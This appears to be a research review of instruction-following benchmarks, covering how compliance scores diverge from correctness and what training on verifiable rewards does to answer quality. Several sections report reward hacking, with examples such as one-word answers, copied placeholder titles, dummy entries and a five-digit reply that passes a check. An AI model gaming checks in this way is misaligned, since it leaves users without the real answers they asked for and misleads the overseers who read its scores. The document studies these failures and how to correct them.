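A wrong answer can still pass when a person or an LLM judge replaces the program. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well LLM judges detect broken constraints by comparing their verdicts with human ones. Its annotators must "focus exclusively on the constraints within the given checklist", so an annotator who notices a false date has nowhere to record it unless the checklist includes accuracy. That restriction is reasonable for a test of judges, but it means that human scores can also ignore correctness.

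A checklist can also include accuracy. Zhou and Shbita reproduce a ComplexBench prompt that asks for a detailed discussion of four classic Chinese novels in at least 500 characters. A program checks the length, and an LLM judge answers the other scoring questions, including whether the information is accurate. The score therefore takes correctness into account, but only to the extent that the judge can detect factual errors about the novels.

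The name of a metric can hide the difference between following instructions and giving a usable answer. *Meeseeks* (2025), a benchmark in which models get feedback and correct their answers, adopts IFEval's strict standard, which measures the share of answers that meet every requirement in the prompt. It renames this share the "Utility Rate" and describes it as the ratio of "truly usable responses". But an answer can meet every stated requirement and still be unusable because its facts are wrong, since people rarely write in a prompt that the facts must be right. Answers that break a requirement may well be unusable, as the name implies.

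### Four possible outcomes

If a test checks both correctness and compliance, each answer falls into one of four groups:

| | Meets every constraint | Breaks at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Joint success | Right answer, wrong form |
| Incorrect | Wrong answer, right form | Fails on both counts |

A compliance score adds up the left column, and an ordinary accuracy score adds up the top row. Neither gives the share in the top left corner, which is what somebody who needs a correct answer in a particular form cares about. The two scores together do narrow it down, as long as they come from the same answers:

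$$P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{compliant}) - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min\big(P(\text{correct}),\, P(\text{compliant})\big)$$

The upper limit holds because answers that pass both checks can't outnumber those that pass one of them. For the lower limit, imagine 100 answers, of which 50 are incorrect and 10 break a constraint. Even if no answer fails on both counts, only 60 fail at all, so at least 40 must pass both. (If the formula gives a negative number, the lower limit is zero.)

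Here are two invented models for which the ranking flips:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and compliant | 45% | 65% |
| Correct only | 5% | 20% |
| Compliant only | 45% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| Compliance score | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Joint success | 45% | 65% |

Model A scores 15 points higher than Model B on compliance but 20 points lower on joint success. A reader couldn't tell this from the compliance scores alone, because a model with 90% compliance could have a joint success rate anywhere from 0% to 90%. The accuracy figures narrow the range to 40–50% for Model A and 60–75% for Model B, so Model B must have the higher joint success rate.

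Joint success also equals the compliance score multiplied by the accuracy of the compliant answers. This is 90% times 50% for Model A and 75% times about 87% for Model B. Compliance scores therefore rank models correctly on joint success when their compliant answers are about equally accurate, or when the models that comply more are also more accurate. One of these conditions often holds across a wide range of models, which would help explain how a test that doesn't check correctness, such as IFEval, can match voters' rankings so well across that range.

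By the same arithmetic, compliance scores are less useful for comparing the top models. If every leading model complies 96% of the time, each one's joint success is at most four points below its accuracy. Nearly all the differences in joint success then come from accuracy, which the compliance score does not measure.

### How often the two come apart

In *SciMIF*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured all four outcomes on science questions. They added constraints to 2,527 questions with known answers from 13 existing datasets in chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics. Some constraints were scientific, such as a required unit or method, and others were general, such as a number of decimal places, JSON format or all lower case. A language model checked that each general constraint left the original right answer valid, and two annotators reviewed every question.

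They then graded each answer twice, once for correctness and once for following the constraints. To grade correctness, a language model compared the answer with the reference answer and was told to ignore broken constraints unless they changed the scientific meaning. Programs checked most of the constraints, and GPT-4.1 judged those that required interpretation, such as whether the answer followed the prescribed steps of analysis.

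For every model in this analysis, fewer than 30% of answers were both correct and compliant with every constraint. Roughly 20% were correct but broke a constraint, and for several models more than 30% met every constraint but were wrong. GPT-5.2 had the highest compliance score, 65.7%, so more than half of its compliant answers must have been wrong.

A correct answer can also fail, as one published example shows. A physics problem asks for the range of resistance that keeps a metal rod still on a pair of rails, and the whole answer must be in lower case. The model derived the correct range, 1.9 to 9.9 ohms, but failed because it used capital letters for symbols such as *R*, *E* and *B*. The problem uses *r* for the battery's internal resistance and *R* for the resistance it asks about. A lower-case answer would have had to use *r* for both or invent a new symbol, so it's hard to see how the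 capitals hurt the user.

Shen and colleagues also measured how strongly correctness and compliance are linked, using the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 means that the two always occur together. Across six models, phi ranged from 0.008 to 0.207. The link was weak, though statistically significant for five of the models. Of the answers that passed at least one of the two checks, only 27% to 36% passed both.

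These figures appear to include a real case of a flipped ranking. InternVL3.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on compliance, 53.1% to 47.4%. But of the InternVL answers that were correct, compliant or both, only 27.0% were both, compared with 36.4% for Claude. From each model's compliance score, this overlap and phi, we calculate that about 23% of all Claude's answers were both correct and compliant, compared with about 17% of InternVL's.

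By the same calculation, about 48% of Claude's compliant answers were correct, compared with 28% of its non-compliant ones. Claude's phi, 0.207, was the highest of the six. For Grok 4 Fast, with a phi of 0.008, both figures were about 39%. Our estimates are rough. They assume that the overlap figures use the same pass mark as the compliance scores, and they put correct but non-compliant answers at between 9% and 18%, a little below the share that Shen and colleagues report.

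### When compliance requires being right

Another science benchmark, *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite pattern. It gave models 334 university-level problems with constraints taken from scientific practice, such as stating assumptions, checking boundary cases, defining symbols and keeping units consistent. Strong models got more than 80% of the answers right, but on problems with more than one constraint, the best model met every constraint only 29.6% of the time. An answer could match the reference number and still fail because it left out the units and a one-line check of them.

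Compliant answers were typically correct in *SciIF*, but many were wrong in *SciMIF*, mostly because the two benchmarks set different constraints. A wrong answer can be written in lower case as easily as a right one, but to pass *SciIF*'s boundary check, a model must substitute the problem's actual values, and the judges reject a check that is mistaken or contradicts the rest of the working. A model that can do this has usually solved the problem. If a model had 80% accuracy and 29.6% compliance on the same answers, between 9.6% and 29.6% of them could be both correct and compliant, and *SciIF*'s results suggest that the share would be near the top of that range.

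Constraints therefore differ in how much they test correctness. A reader learns nothing about an answer's content from its comma count, a little from a required unit, and a lot from a worked check of the result. A compliance score that includes many such checks should be a better measure of whether an answer is useful, though it takes more work to grade.

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, scores correctness and instruction-following together. It takes multiple-choice questions from five existing tests and asks models to alter the right answer, such as by printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards or adding one to it if it is a number. Only one output is then acceptable, so a program can check it by exact match, without a judge. If the answer is Paris and the instruction is to use capitals, only "PARIS" passes.

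A wrong output can suggest why the model failed. If the correct output is "PARIS", then "Paris" suggests that the model didn't follow the instruction to use capitals, "LONDON" suggests that it didn't know the answer, and "London" suggests both. Murthy and colleagues could automatically classify about 80% of errors this way.

GPT-4o picked the right option 81% of the time when it only had to give the option's letter, but averaged about 52% with the added instructions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, fell from 36% to 3%. These models are now old. Spelling a phrase backwards is also hard for a language model, which processes text in chunks of several letters, so the drop does not come purely from ignoring instructions. Some models may have attempted them and failed. The method still shows that a program can reliably check both whether an answer is correct and whether it follows the instructions.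 However, it works only for short answers with one right version, and few people ask a chatbot to spell its answers backwards.

### Why measure compliance on its own?

One good reason to test compliance separately from correctness is that a program can settle whether an answer complies. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which studies whether AI systems work in the way they were told to, counts this as a critical advantage of tests like IFEval. It also points out that following an instruction such as "read each file individually" leaves no trace in the finished text, so no program can check it there.

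Judging content brings back disagreement between judges, even in science. Su and colleagues used two LLM judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which at first gave pass rates of 68.7% and 88.0%. One judge might accept an error of 0.1 in a result while another insisted on 0.01. After the researchers wrote the thresholds into the judges' instructions, the rates were much closer, at 79.1% and 81.4%. But someone had to find the disagreements and decide each threshold, which isn't necessary when a program only counts commas.

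Separate scores also show a developer what to fix. Two models might both have 60% joint success, one because it often gets facts wrong and the other because it often ignores the required format. These problems need different remedies. Zhou and Shbita found a similar problem with an average score when they had models turn written descriptions into diagrams. Adding examples to the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.7 to 80.6 but lowered its overall score, an average over several criteria. A developer who looked only at the average would have dropped a change that improved the model's logic.

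A test meant to measure only compliance can also pick up differences in ability. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, show how this happens and how to prevent it. They gave five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, altered versions of familiar tasks. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem, so a model that gave the usual correct answer had not followed the instruction.

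Counting how often a model gives the original answer instead of the altered one across all questions can make a weak model seem better at following instructions than it is. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smallest model gave the original answer instead of double that answer only a moderate 27% of the time, but it could solve only 27% of the problems under normal instructions. When it couldn't find the original answer, it couldn't wrongly repeat it, so those problems didn't count as failures to follow the instruction.

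Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the questions that the model answers correctly under normal instructions. Their instruction-following failure rate is

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\text{ordinary right answer under the altered instruction} \mid \text{right under the normal one})$$

On those arithmetic problems, the smallest model's rate was 61%, more than twice the raw figure. On a school reading test, the rate fell from 96% for the smallest model to 4% for the largest. But larger models didn't always do better. On another arithmetic set, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% of the problems but failed to double the answer in 18% of those it could solve, compared with 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

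The measure counts a failure only when the model repeats the ordinary right answer, so a model that is told to double 12 and answers 30 isn't counted as failing. It also tests weak models only on the questions that are easiest for them. All five models come from one family, and each task has only one kind of altered instruction. Still, the principle of testing instruction following on work a model can already do is useful well beyond these tasks.

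### Tasks with no single right answer

IFEval also includes prompts that ask for a limerick, a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, and a children's riddle with no commas. Zhou and Shbita call such tasks ill-defined, because success depends on interpretation and many outputs are acceptable. No reference answer could cover every good poem, so it makes sense that the reference field is empty for these prompts.

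Even when a task has no single right answer, many answers are wrong. Zhou and Shbita quote a request for a story that is told by a man and includes conversation. A single letter doesn't meet that request, and neither does a story in which nobody speaks. A grader can check these requirements without judging how good the story is. For open-ended tasks, such checks can take the place of correctness. The rest is a matter of taste, for which readers' preferences are better evidence than any answer key.

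Zhou and Shbita recommend that benchmarks state which aspects of an answer they measure and explicitly exclude the rest. That is enough when the person using the score has another way to check the content. For example, a company may have already confirmed that three models extract the right figures from its invoices, and now want to know which one reliably returns valid JSON. A test that ignores correctness works well for that company, and for a researcher who wants to isolate one skill.

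Passing wrong answers is a defect in an instruction-following test when its score is used alone and the facts matter. One IFEval prompt asks how to repair a ship's hull after a storm, in fewer than ten sentences that end with "That is all you need!" An answer with dangerously wrong repair advice can get full marks. Adding a separate knowledge test helps only partly, because it uses different questions. A model may do well on each test but make mistakes when it has to recall facts and follow a format at once, and constraints can themselves make a model less accurate. The safest approach is to grade the same answers for both accuracy and instruction following, as *SciMIF* and *SciIF* do.

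How well a score that ignores correctness predicts user experience depends on how user experience is defined. Voters on Chatbot Arena sometimes miss factual errors, so a fluent wrong answer can win a vote as well as pass an instruction-following test. Such a score may therefore predict votes better than it predicts whether advice works when somebody tries it.

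## Does training for these tests make answers worse?

When developers reward a model only for passing constraint checks, its compliance score rises but the quality of its answers usually falls, sometimes until the whole answer is a single word. However, some models trained this way give more answers that are both correct and compliant, and several corrections keep part of the gain in compliance with little loss of quality.

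### Rewarding answers that pass

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, applied it to constraints in these steps:

1. Take an ordinary request from a public dataset and append up to six constraints that a program can check, leaving out combinations that contradict each other.
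2. Have the model write 16 different answers.
3. Run the checking program on every answer.
4. Adjust the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely.
5. Repeat with tens of thousands of other prompts.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt with *n* constraints as the share of constraints it meets:

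$$r(c, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(c_i, y)$$

Each *v* is 1 if the answer meets that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't include the user's request. One prompt asks what a Python function does and forbids using any word more than five times. A careful explanation would score 0 if it used "the" six times, but any one-word answer would score 1. A model trained on this reward answered the prompt with the single word "config".

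Bayes' rule shows what is missing. For a given request *x* with constraints *c*, the probability of an answer *y* is proportional to the product of two terms:

$$P(\text{constraints met, given } x \text{ and } y) \times P(y \text{, given } x \text{ alone})$$

A good answer must meet the constraints and also be a likely answer to the request alone, but the checking program rewards only meeting the constraints. Training includes a small penalty for drifting away from the original model, which indirectly and somewhat encourages normal answers. In these experiments, the penalty was too weak to keep answers from getting worse.

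### The cost in general quality

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters, in this way. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. They describe the harm to other tests as slight. That description fits the results on the school mathematics test GSM8K (84.3 to 83.2) and the knowledge test MMLU (68.7 to 66.4), but the score on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares general answers, fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3.

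In one example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include "interview" at least five times, along with four other keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the question about the flower shop.

They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts addressed each request with its constraints removed. The original model's answers scored higher than the trained model's on both tests, even though the trained model met more constraints.

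### The same requests with and without constraints

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in leading commercial and open models. They had each model answer IFBench's requests twice, once with the added constraints and once without. The checking program measured compliance, and three LLM judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer addressed the request, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

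Every model in the comparison did well without the constraints, but quality fell when they were added, and it fell furthest for the models with the highest compliance. Yoon and colleagues single out DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, for high compliance and low quality. In the most striking example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check and scored 2.00.

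Among these models, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the benchmark's own prompts. But the damage appears when a user sets the sort of constraint IFBench tests, so someone who never does may find DeepSeek V4 Pro excellent.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The judges rated each answer against the request alone, so they could mark an answer down for obeying a constraint they hadn't seen. That doesn't justify answering with the five digits, because an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers. LLM judges also tend to favor longer answers, and no human users rated any of these.

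A comparison between companies can't show that the training caused the problem, since their models differ in many other ways. Three pairs of OLMo 3 models are better evidence, because each pair is the same open model before and after reinforcement learning. In all three, the later version complied more but answered less well. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not have caused all of the decline in quality.

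Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves, on Tülu 3 8B and on two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each Qwen3 model both with and without its reasoning mode, which made five versions in total. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Average quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in every version.

Broader tests showed a similar split. On ComplexBench, Tülu 3's score for format rose from 51.4 to 55.4, while its score for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9 to 50.0. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in reasoning mode held up better and improved on AdvancedIF, from 41.1% to 44.6%. The side effects therefore vary with the model.

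### Harder tasks, divided objectives and exploited checkers

Quality can fall for three different reasons, and each would need a different response.

A constraint can make the task harder. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary under that rule will be worse than the best summary without it, however good the model is. Focusing a model's effort or training on the constraints can also make it do the task less well, even though a good answer could satisfy both. Finally, a model can exploit the checker by writing something that passes without really attempting the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

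Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where a model passed the check both before and after training, and by 2.05 points where it had failed before and now passed. Harder tasks can't explain the first drop, because the request and the constraints were the same and both answers complied. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 also suggests that harder tasks aren't the cause, because those prompts had no added constraints.

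The most direct evidence that models exploit automated checks comes from *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which uses trap instructions designed to tempt a model into a shortcut. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as the pattern. A model that copies the pattern passes the format check without writing a title. Writing a title is easy, so the task's difficulty doesn't explain the failure. The traps also catch dummy list entries, empty section markers and repetition such as "p p p". When Guo and colleagues trained a model with checking programs alone, the share of traps that caught it peaked at 66%. Ordinary prompts don't invite shortcuts so openly, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model would take them in normal use.

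Training models to follow constraints can also make them worse at tasks that have none. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on constraints and then gave them competition mathematics problems. As training went on, the models solved fewer problems, even with 32 tries at each. They had stopped working step by step and started giving direct answers, often with "Answer" as the first word. When the researchers forced the trained models to begin the way the original models did, they solved more problems. The models still had the mathematical ability, but training on constraints had taught them a habit that interfered with using it. The habit may have begun as a shortcut, since a direct answer offers fewer chances to break a constraint. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a model got worse because its training objectives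 conflicted or because it exploited the checker.

Wei and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the training can do some good. They tested a constraint-trained version of Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematics problems with constraints and counted the answers that were both correct and compliant:

| | Correct | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, before training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
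| MathIF, after training | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |
| ReasonIF, before training | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| ReasonIF, after training | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

Joint success, meaning answers that were both compliant and correct, rose on both MathIF and ReasonIF, but only about a third as much as compliance did. We calculate that the share of compliant answers that were also correct fell from 38% to 34% on MathIF and from 46% to 44% on ReasonIF. The model improved for users who need a correct answer in a set format, but far less than its compliance score suggests. Mathematics may be a favorable case, because its answers are either right or wrong and can't become shallower, as explanations can.

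### Constraints the model had already met

Constraints can interfere with a task even when nobody is training the model on them. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measure this with SUSTAINSCORE. They collect the tasks that a model solves, extract constraints from its own successful answers, and ask it to solve the same tasks again with those constraints in the prompt. If the answer happened to use a system of two equations, the new prompt might require a system of two equations. The score is the share of tasks the model still solves:

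$$\text{SUSTAINSCORE} = P(\text{solves the task with the constraints} \mid \text{solved it without them})$$

Each new prompt has five constraints, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. Scripts extract lengths and keywords, and a language model describes the method, style and structure. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 matched the original answer.

The researchers tested 21 models on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. All of them lost some tasks. Here are five, with their instruction-level IFEval scores:

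| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Combining facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 61.2 | 77.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.4 | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 | 82.3 |

GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM-Z1-32B have nearly the same IFEval scores but differ by up to 13 points on SUSTAINSCORE, which measures how well a model keeps solving tasks under constraints. Across all 21 models, we calculate a rank correlation of 0.64 between IFEval and average SUSTAINSCORE. IFEval scores therefore partly predict this ability but leave much of the difference between models unexplained.

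In another test, eight models had to re-solve mathematics problems they had solved before, this time including between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions. They met the keyword constraints more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords.

In these tests, a correct answer that meets the constraints always exists, because the model has already written one. That rules out the kind of difficulty seen in the alphabet summary. But a model that happened to write 87 words may have much more trouble writing exactly 87 words when told to. The results by type suggest this, since single constraints on length and keywords lowered scores the most (to averages of 77.2 and 77.4) and those on method and structure the least (84.1 and 85.0).

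Some of the loss also comes from the change in wording, since a model may solve a borderline problem under one wording and fail it under another. Qi and colleagues checked this by padding mathematics prompts to the same length as the constrained ones without adding constraints. They call the resulting drop negligible, but by our calculation, the six models in that check lost an average of 5.4% of their solved problems with padding and 10.6% with constraints. About half of the apparent interference in mathematics may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. They didn't report such a check for programming, where the losses are much larger.

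Failures can also be less serious than they look. In a sample of 50, the researchers found faulty reasoning, but also correct solutions that failed for reasons such as a missing unit or a format the grader didn't recognize. With these reservations, SUSTAINSCORE is good evidence for a divided objective, because the models obeyed the constraints and lost track of the task even though they were offered no reward for doing so.

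### Does it help to reason first?

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before the final answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that this usually makes models worse at following instructions, though it might be expected to help them keep track of constraints. When models were told to think step by step, compliance fell for all but one of them on IFEval and for every one on ComplexBench. The drops on IFEval ranged from tiny (90.6% to 90.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to large (75.2% to 59.0% for Llama 3 8B).

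They then read the affected answers and found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON or use the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned its content without accounting for the word limit, or added a helpful comment to an answer that was supposed to contain only a quotation.

Telling a model to think changes the prompt as well as the reasoning. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, and found that the average effect was small. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. Three of the four Hunyuan models tested, which are made by Tencent, gained between 1.5 and 3.3 points, and the fourth stayed level.

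The average changes were small, but for Qwen3, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Reasoning helped with constraints that require counting or coordinating the whole answer, and it hurt with those that a single stray word or comma can break. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints this way after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Length explains much of the harm, since the loss on the easily broken constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when he compared only answers of similar length.

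Reasoning can lower a model's score on IFEval and raise it on other tests. Yoon and colleagues report scores for the two Qwen3 models before any further training. With reasoning on, the models scored 3.5 and 2.4 points lower on IFEval but higher on all nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. The larger model's pass rate on AdvancedIF was 41.1% with reasoning and 30.9% without. The reasoning mode had a much higher length limit and slightly different settings, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a developer who switched reasoning off to gain a few points on IFEval would probably be making a mistake.

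Models may still do poorly on very long lists of constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that compliance drops for nearly all models when a prompt has more than 15 constraints, and drops more sharply for reasoning models such as Qwen3.

Attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input, may explain some of this. Li and colleagues found that attention to the constraints fell after reasoning, when compliance also fell. Qi and colleagues found that attention to the constraints was higher when models got the task wrong. Both results are consistent with a trade-off between doing the task and following its constraints, but neither group tested whether changing the attention changes the answers.

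Some failures can be fixed without retraining. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide when a model should reason, which brought Llama 3 8B back up from 59.0% to 69.7%. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds instructions that reconcile competing demands. For example, if an explanation must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the added instruction might be to use bullet points for the key details. The method cut violations by 39% compared with the plain prompt.

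### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the loss of general quality by adding a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people like, to the reward. An answer that passes the check gains an extra point if the preference model rates it above a threshold and loses half a point if not. With this reward, Tülu 3 recovered most of its general quality, scoring 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench, where it scored 30.

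Guo and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether each answer did what the user actually wanted, and gave no reward to answers that didn't. This lowered the share of traps that caught the trained model from 14.5% to 7.6%. Training without this check led to far more shortcuts but a higher IFEval score, 90.0% compared with 87.4% for their best model trained with the check.

Yoon and colleagues wanted a correction that needs no judge. Their method, CALIF, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and calculates how likely that copy would be to write the answer if it had seen only the request:

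$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For a request to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence, the original model's answer scored -1.25, or a typical probability of about 29% per token. The model trained only on the checker wrote one sentence about relativistic speed and then "Every sentence ends with an emoji." Its answer scored -5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

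Rewarding likelihood alone creates a new shortcut, because the most predictable text is repetitive. When the researchers tried it on the smallest Qwen3 model, its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the quality of its answers fell by half. CALIF therefore sets two limits on likelihood for each prompt. The lower limit is the likelihood of an answer the original model wrote with the constraints, and the upper limit is the likelihood of an answer it wrote without them. Answers between the limits get the checker's reward plus a small bonus, answers below the lower limit get only the checker's reward, and answers above the upper limit get nothing.

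The table shows the results for that model on IFBench:

| Reward | Compliance | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Checker and likelihood, no limits | 36.8% | 1.91 |
| Checker and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 |

Across all five versions, CALIF raised average compliance from 27.0% to 34.6% and slightly raised quality, to 4.59. On AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone beat them in 14. Using an LLM judge's score as the bonus usually gave higher quality than CALIF but lower compliance, and requires running the judge throughout training.

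CALIF kept about 43% of the compliance gain from checker-only training. The rest of the gain may have depended largely on answers that users wouldn't want, but some of it could be real skill that the correction suppresses. In direct comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the CALIF answer 71% of the time and the checker-only answer 15% of the time. A buyer who looked only at average IFBench compliance would choose the checker-only models, which lead by 10 points.

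## Do the tests resemble the instructions people give?

Program-checked tests look little like what people ask chatbots to do. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called RealInstruct by splitting 302 requests from real users into 1,055 constraints. Only 6.3% of those constraints matched any of IFEval's 25 constraint types, and 11 of the types never appeared.

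The requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared. The researchers kept only English requests with constraints, and removed any that were about code or made no sense without earlier messages. They used GPT-4 to separate each request into a task and its constraints, then corrected or rewrote 42.4% of the results and sorted the constraints by hand. The table shows some of their categories, and the last column is our judgment.

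| Kind of constraint | Share | Example | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include something specific | 26.4% | Present both sides of an argument | Rarely |
| Do something for each item | 6.4% | Recommend three dishes for each restaurant | Rarely |
| Tone or writing style | 5.9% | Write as Taylor Swift would | No |
| Leave something out | 5.3% | No hashtags | Sometimes |
| Format | 3.7% | Answer in JSON | Usually |
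| Number of words | 2.7% | 100 to 150 words | Yes |
| Audience | 2.4% | Simple enough for a five-year-old | No |
| Role | 2.4% | Answer as a health expert | No |
| Forbidden words | 0.2% | Leave out "dear diary" | Yes |
| How often a phrase appears | 0.2% | Use the main keyword three times | Yes |

Tone, audience and role together make up 10.6% of the constraints, more than all the constraints that match IFEval's combined. Forbidden words and phrase counts, which IFEval tests often, account for two constraints each. Another 28.8% of the constraints fit no category, including a request for text that would get past AI detectors.

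Some users do care about constraints that a program can check. One wanted a funny holiday post for Twitter with no hashtags, and all four models that Ferraz and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, added hashtags, an error that a one-line program could have caught.

Ferraz and colleagues also estimate that only about 30% of requests to chatbots contain constraints, so even a perfectly realistic instruction-following test would leave out most of what people ask. Their sample is small, and people who share conversations may not be typical, but a much larger collection suggests the same pattern.

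### Thousands of requests from Chatbot Arena

*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collects 7,523 requests that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena, with 24,731 different constraints. The most common kinds specified what content to include, avoid or emphasize. Requests had 3.25 constraints on average. IFEval prompts have fewer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that 56.4% have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three, which averages about 1.5 per prompt.

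In one of the requests, the user wants the model to act as a yoga coach whose student has made three mistakes in a pose. The coach must point out all three, mention no others, speak directly to the student and be both professional and encouraging. A program could search for the words "spine" and "knees", but it couldn't check whether the coach sounded encouraging or had added a fourth criticism.

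Playing a role can also affect how well a model follows constraints that a program can check. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* gave models a role to play along with IFEval-style constraints. The role interfered most with constraints that competed with the role's content, and less with those requiring titles and section labels. Models may therefore follow instructions less well than their IFEval scores suggest when people ask them to be a strict editor or a friendly tutor.

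WildIFEval over-represents people who spell out what they want, because Lior and colleagues used a language model to pick the 10% of requests that most clearly contained constraints. They also left out code and everything after a user's first message. GPT-4o listed the constraints in each request using a prompt adapted from Ferraz and colleagues, whose own lists needed a lot of correction, so some of the 24,731 constraints are probably wrong or incomplete. Some of the longest lists came from people trying to trick a model into breaking its rules.

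People also leave many expectations unstated. Someone who asks for a condolence note rarely adds "don't be cheerful", and anyone asking for a recipe assumes the dish will be edible. A researcher who lists the instructions in a prompt will miss these expectations. Samsung's TRUEBench, a test of workplace tasks in 12 languages, includes implicit constraints to try to cover them, but someone still has to guess what the user would have wanted.

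### Do real requests change the ranking?

An unrealistic test can still rank models correctly, just as an eye chart can measure eyesight even though people rarely read rows of random letters. The evidence is mixed on whether IFEval does this.

Results from Ferraz and colleagues suggest that IFEval can exaggerate the difference between two models. GPT-4 met every constraint on 79.3% of IFEval's prompts, and Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did so on 60.1%. On the real requests, the figures were 78.8% and 76.8%, a gap that could easily be chance with 302 prompts. Mistral's prompts had an added reminder to follow the constraints, but this was true on both tests. One explanation is that small models find artificial constraints harder than the things people usually ask for. An LLM judge that overlooks some failures could also make the two models look more alike than they are.

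Lior and colleagues found much closer agreement with IFEval. They tested 14 models, from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, on real requests, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer met each constraint. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.90 with IFEval's, which means about 95% of pairs of models were in the same order. But it agreed at least as well with the rankings from the knowledge test MMLU (0.96) and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions (0.93), neither of which includes writing instructions. With so few models, the differences between these figures mean little. Rankings often agree this closely across a wide range of models, which differ mainly in general ability.

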